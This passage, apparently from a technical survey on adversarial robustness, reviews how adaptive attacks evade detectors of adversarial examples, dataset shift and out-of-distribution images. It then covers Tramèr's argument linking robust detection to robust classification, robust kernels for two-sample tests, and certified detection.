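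The results also suggest that a better attack on USAD may exist. With ten inputs, the attack on VD reduced that test's power to 19%. If PCD still detected 49% of those batches, as it does with ordinary PGD, at least one of the two tests would raise an alarm on at most 68% of them. Yet USAD detected 82% of the batches that were meant to evade both tests. This could be because a combined statistic can be more powerful than two separate tests, but the attack on USAD may also have been weaker than it could have been.

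SAMMD's designers tested it against an adaptive attack in 2021 and reported that it was secure, but Kaya and colleagues evaded it a year later. A detector's measured power against its designers' adaptive attack is only an upper limit on its power against the best attack. USAD's figures are better evidence than tests against PGD alone, but attacks by people with no stake in the detector would provide much better evidence.

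### Detectors of single inputs, shift and OOD inputs

Kaya and colleagues built their attack for batch tests but also tried it, unchanged, on four detectors that judge one input at a time. The table gives the false-positive rate at a 95% detection rate, where random guessing would also give 95%.

| Detector | Ordinary PGD | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | 40 | 95 |
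| I-Defender, which models the features of each class | 34 | 92 |
| Odds, which checks how class scores react to noise | 56 | 88 |
| JTLA, which combines nearest-neighbour statistics from many layers | 83 | 90 |

Only the density score fell to the level of random guessing, but a detector that flags 88% of clean inputs is hardly usable. JTLA was already poor against PGD, so its small decline is weak evidence of resistance.

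Dataset-shift detectors failed more completely. One test compared photographs of Boeing 737s and 747s and detected the difference every time with 100 images of each. After the attack on the 747 images, its detection rate was 0%, even with 300. A second test detected artificial snow in Tiny ImageNet photographs every time, but the attack reduced its detection rate to 0% as well.

Rabanser and colleagues had speculated that shifts invisible to such a test are very rare when nobody is trying to evade it. These results don't contradict that, because natural shifts, such as those caused by snow or a hospital's new scanner, aren't designed to evade the test. The danger is greater where someone controls the data and benefits from hiding a shift, such as a supplier who sells mislabelled or low-quality images to a company that tests each delivery.

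When ReAct, the OOD detector that caps large features, was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it accepted 19% of SVHN house numbers before the attack and 95% after it, so it could no longer tell the two datasets apart. The perturbations were a third of the size allowed in the other experiments. OOD inputs may be easier to disguise than adversarial examples because they only have to fool the detector. An adversarial example must also fool the classifier, but every label a CIFAR-10 classifier can give a house number is already wrong.

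### Why a robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to expect repeated failures, at least for detectors that judge single inputs. Without that reason, the failures might mean only that nobody has found the right detector yet.

Take a classifier that can also reject an input. Call it robust on a clean input x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version of x within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that never rejects:

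1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts, return its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of this one for an input that the detector accepts, and return that input's label. If there is none, guess.

The new classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2, to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, its label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search will find an accepted input within ε/2 of x̂, because x is one such input. The search may return a different one, x′, but x′ is still within ε of x, since both are within ε/2 of x̂. The detector accepts x′, so its label is also right.

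Suppose each input is a single number. A detector labels values below 0.4 "cat" and values above 0.6 "dog", and rejects the rest. It is robust at ε = 0.2 on a clean cat with the value 0.35, since it either labels every value from 0.15 to 0.55 "cat" or rejects it. An attacker moves the cat by 0.1, to 0.45, and the detector rejects it. The search then covers the values within 0.1 of that input, from 0.35 to 0.55, and the only ones the detector accepts are below 0.4 and labelled "cat".

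Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

The search in step 2 is far too slow for real images, so the proof doesn't provide a usable classifier, but it is useful for checking claims about detectors. Tramèr points out that the new classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and that a shortage of data, rather than of computing power, seems to limit robust classifiers. If so, a claim to detect attacks at ε is about as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at ε/2. He acknowledges that unlimited computation at prediction time hasn't been shown to be unhelpful, so the check can give reason to doubt a claim but can't refute it.

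Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors. He estimated the share of inputs on which each was claimed to be robust by subtracting the classifier's clean error rate, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate from 100%. For JTLA on CIFAR-10, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which leaves at least 56%. He compared this share with the accuracy of the best robust classifiers of the time at half the distance. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

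| Detector | Data | Claimed robustness at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 56 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis score | CIFAR-10 | 81 | 59 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST | 99 | 72 |
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 43 | 36 |
| Extra output class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 98 | 94 |
| Odds | CIFAR-10 | 66 | 79 |

Twelve of the 14 papers made claims that implied a classifier better than any that existed. Tramèr describes these classifiers as far beyond the best available, but this description fits the first three rows of the table much better than the next two. Most of the papers tested only fixed attacks but treated the results as if they covered every attack.

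One claim for JTLA fails because it rests on MNIST results for perturbations larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed such large perturbations could often submit a genuine image of the other digit, which no detector could reject without also rejecting clean data.

Tramèr's check tests only whether a detector's claim is plausible, so a detector can pass it and still fail. The Odds detector passes, but other researchers had already broken it with an adaptive attack, and Kaya and colleagues' attack reduced its performance to near chance.

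### Applying the argument to batches

Tramèr's proof concerns single inputs, but it works for any measure of distance, so a whole batch can take the place of the input.

Suppose a batch detector raises no alarm on a clean batch, and the classifier mislabels at most 40% of it. Suppose also that whenever an attacker changes each image by up to ε, either the detector raises an alarm or the classifier still mislabels at most 40% of the batch. If the attacker changes each image by at most ε/2 and the detector raises an alarm, the defender can search for a batch that causes no alarm and whose images are each within ε/2 of those received. The search always succeeds because the original clean batch qualifies. Each image in the batch it finds is within ε of the original, so the classifier mislabels at most 40% of them. This gives a slow way to label at least 60% of the batch correctly when the attacker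 changes each image by at most ε/2.

The argument also applies to batch detectors, but its conclusion is much weaker because much less is claimed for them. Against ordinary PGD at ε = 4/255, USAD flagged 90% of 50-image windows in which 40% of the images were adversarial, and every window with a higher share. If that held against all attacks, it would imply a method that classifies about 60% of images correctly in most windows at ε = 2/255. In Tramèr's comparison, an ordinary robust classifier already classified 85% correctly at that distance. USAD's claims don't imply a breakthrough, so Tramèr's check gives no reason to disbelieve them.

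The check would matter for a more ambitious batch detector, such as one that could reliably flag any window with more than 10% errors at 8/255. That detector would imply a method that classifies 90% of inputs correctly at 4/255, where the best classifier in Tramèr's comparison got about 79%. Such a result would be suspicious but not absurd, since a method that labels a whole batch together might do better than one that labels each image alone. A detector that uses large windows can catch small adversarial fractions when the attacker ignores it, but the extended argument suggests that it may not do so when the attacker knows about it, however large the window.

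### Training the test against attacks

Adversarial training made classifiers more robust, and a similar idea works for two-sample tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, first measured how easily an attacker could hide a real difference between two datasets. They attacked six tests at once, including MMD with Gaussian and learned kernels and classifier-based tests, on two artificial datasets (Blob and HDGM), particle-physics data (Higgs), MNIST and CIFAR-10.

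Without an attack, at least one of the six tests detected the difference every time on all five datasets. Under attack, at least one test detected it only 43% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 21% on MNIST. Even the 21% may overstate the protection, because six tests with a 5% false-alarm rate each would, if independent, raise at least one false alarm 26% of the time. Running several ordinary tests together is therefore a poor defence against an attacker who expects all of them.

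Xu and colleagues then trained a kernel on attacked data, so that it learned to rely on differences an attacker can't easily remove. The table compares the power of this robust kernel with that of the same type of kernel trained normally.

| Dataset | Ordinary kernel, no attack | Ordinary kernel, attacked | Robust kernel, no attack | Robust kernel, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 9 | 100 | 98 |
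| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 19 | 100 | 91 |
| Blob | 100 | 13 | 100 | 19 |
| Higgs | 100 | 3 | 53 | 23 |
| HDGM | 100 | 26 | 61 | 0 |

The robust kernel worked very well on both image datasets and lost no power on unattacked data. On the other three datasets it offered little or no protection, and on Higgs and HDGM it also lost much of its power on unattacked data. Xu and colleagues think that the training examples may have been too difficult to learn from and that robustness may need more data.

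The image results are encouraging, but they don't show that the kernel would catch adversarial examples. The attacks hid a difference that already existed between two datasets, such as a difference in what the images show. With adversarial examples, both sets start as clean images from the same distribution, and the attack creates the only difference. A kernel that is insensitive to small perturbations may fail to detect that difference. Xu and colleagues also evaluated the robust kernel against an attack that had to evade seven tests at once, so an attack on that kernel alone might be more effective.

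Another option is to combine a detector with a robust classifier, as Kaya and colleagues did with an adversarially trained network. This made evasion harder, but most attacked batches still went undetected. Their attack fooled the network 42% of the time, and SAMMD flagged 37% of batches of 300 attacked images, compared with 6% for the ordinary ResNet-50. The batches included attacked images whether or not they had fooled the network. With larger perturbations, the attack fooled the network 82% of the time and SAMMD flagged 46% of batches.

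### Certified detection

All the results so far depend on how good the attack was. A certified defence instead has a mathematical proof that covers every perturbation within the budget. One way to get such a proof is to track the range of possible values through the network. For example, if a score is 2a − b and an attacker can change a and b by up to 0.1 each, the score can change by at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives limits on the network's output, although the limits get looser as the network gets deeper.

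Certified detectors of adversarial examples protect only a minority of images. Tramèr compares a certified CIFAR-10 detector from 2021, which is provably robust on 37% of images at a distance of 8/255, with a certified classifier that is provably robust on 39% at 4/255. When both distances are doubled, the figures are 32% for the detector and 33% for the classifier. This close match supports his view that letting a defence reject inputs roughly doubles the distance it can cover and achieves little else.

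Julian Bitterwolf, Alexander Meinke and Matthias Hein showed in 2020 how to train a classifier whose confidence provably stays low on many OOD images and on all slightly altered versions of them. In 2022 they combined a certified detector with an ordinary classifier to avoid most of the accuracy loss that certified training usually causes. Such guarantees address the kind of attack that defeated ReAct, but they hold only within the perturbation budget and only for OOD images on which the proof succeeds, so the detector may still fail on an unfamiliar kind of input.

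A certified score could also protect a batch test against an attacker trying to hide a shift. In the earlier example with normal scores, detecting a shift of 0.5 with 97% power took 50 inputs. Suppose a proof shows that an attacker can lower each score by at most 0.2. The average score of a shifted batch then still rises by at least 0.3, and a batch of about 139 inputs restores the 97% power, whatever the attack.

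The same guarantee does not help detect adversarial examples made from clean images. If small perturbations can barely change the score, an altered image scores almost the same as its clean original, and the detector accepts both. The stable score needed to detect hidden shifts is therefore unsuitable for detecting adversarial examples, which requires a score that small perturbations inevitably change.
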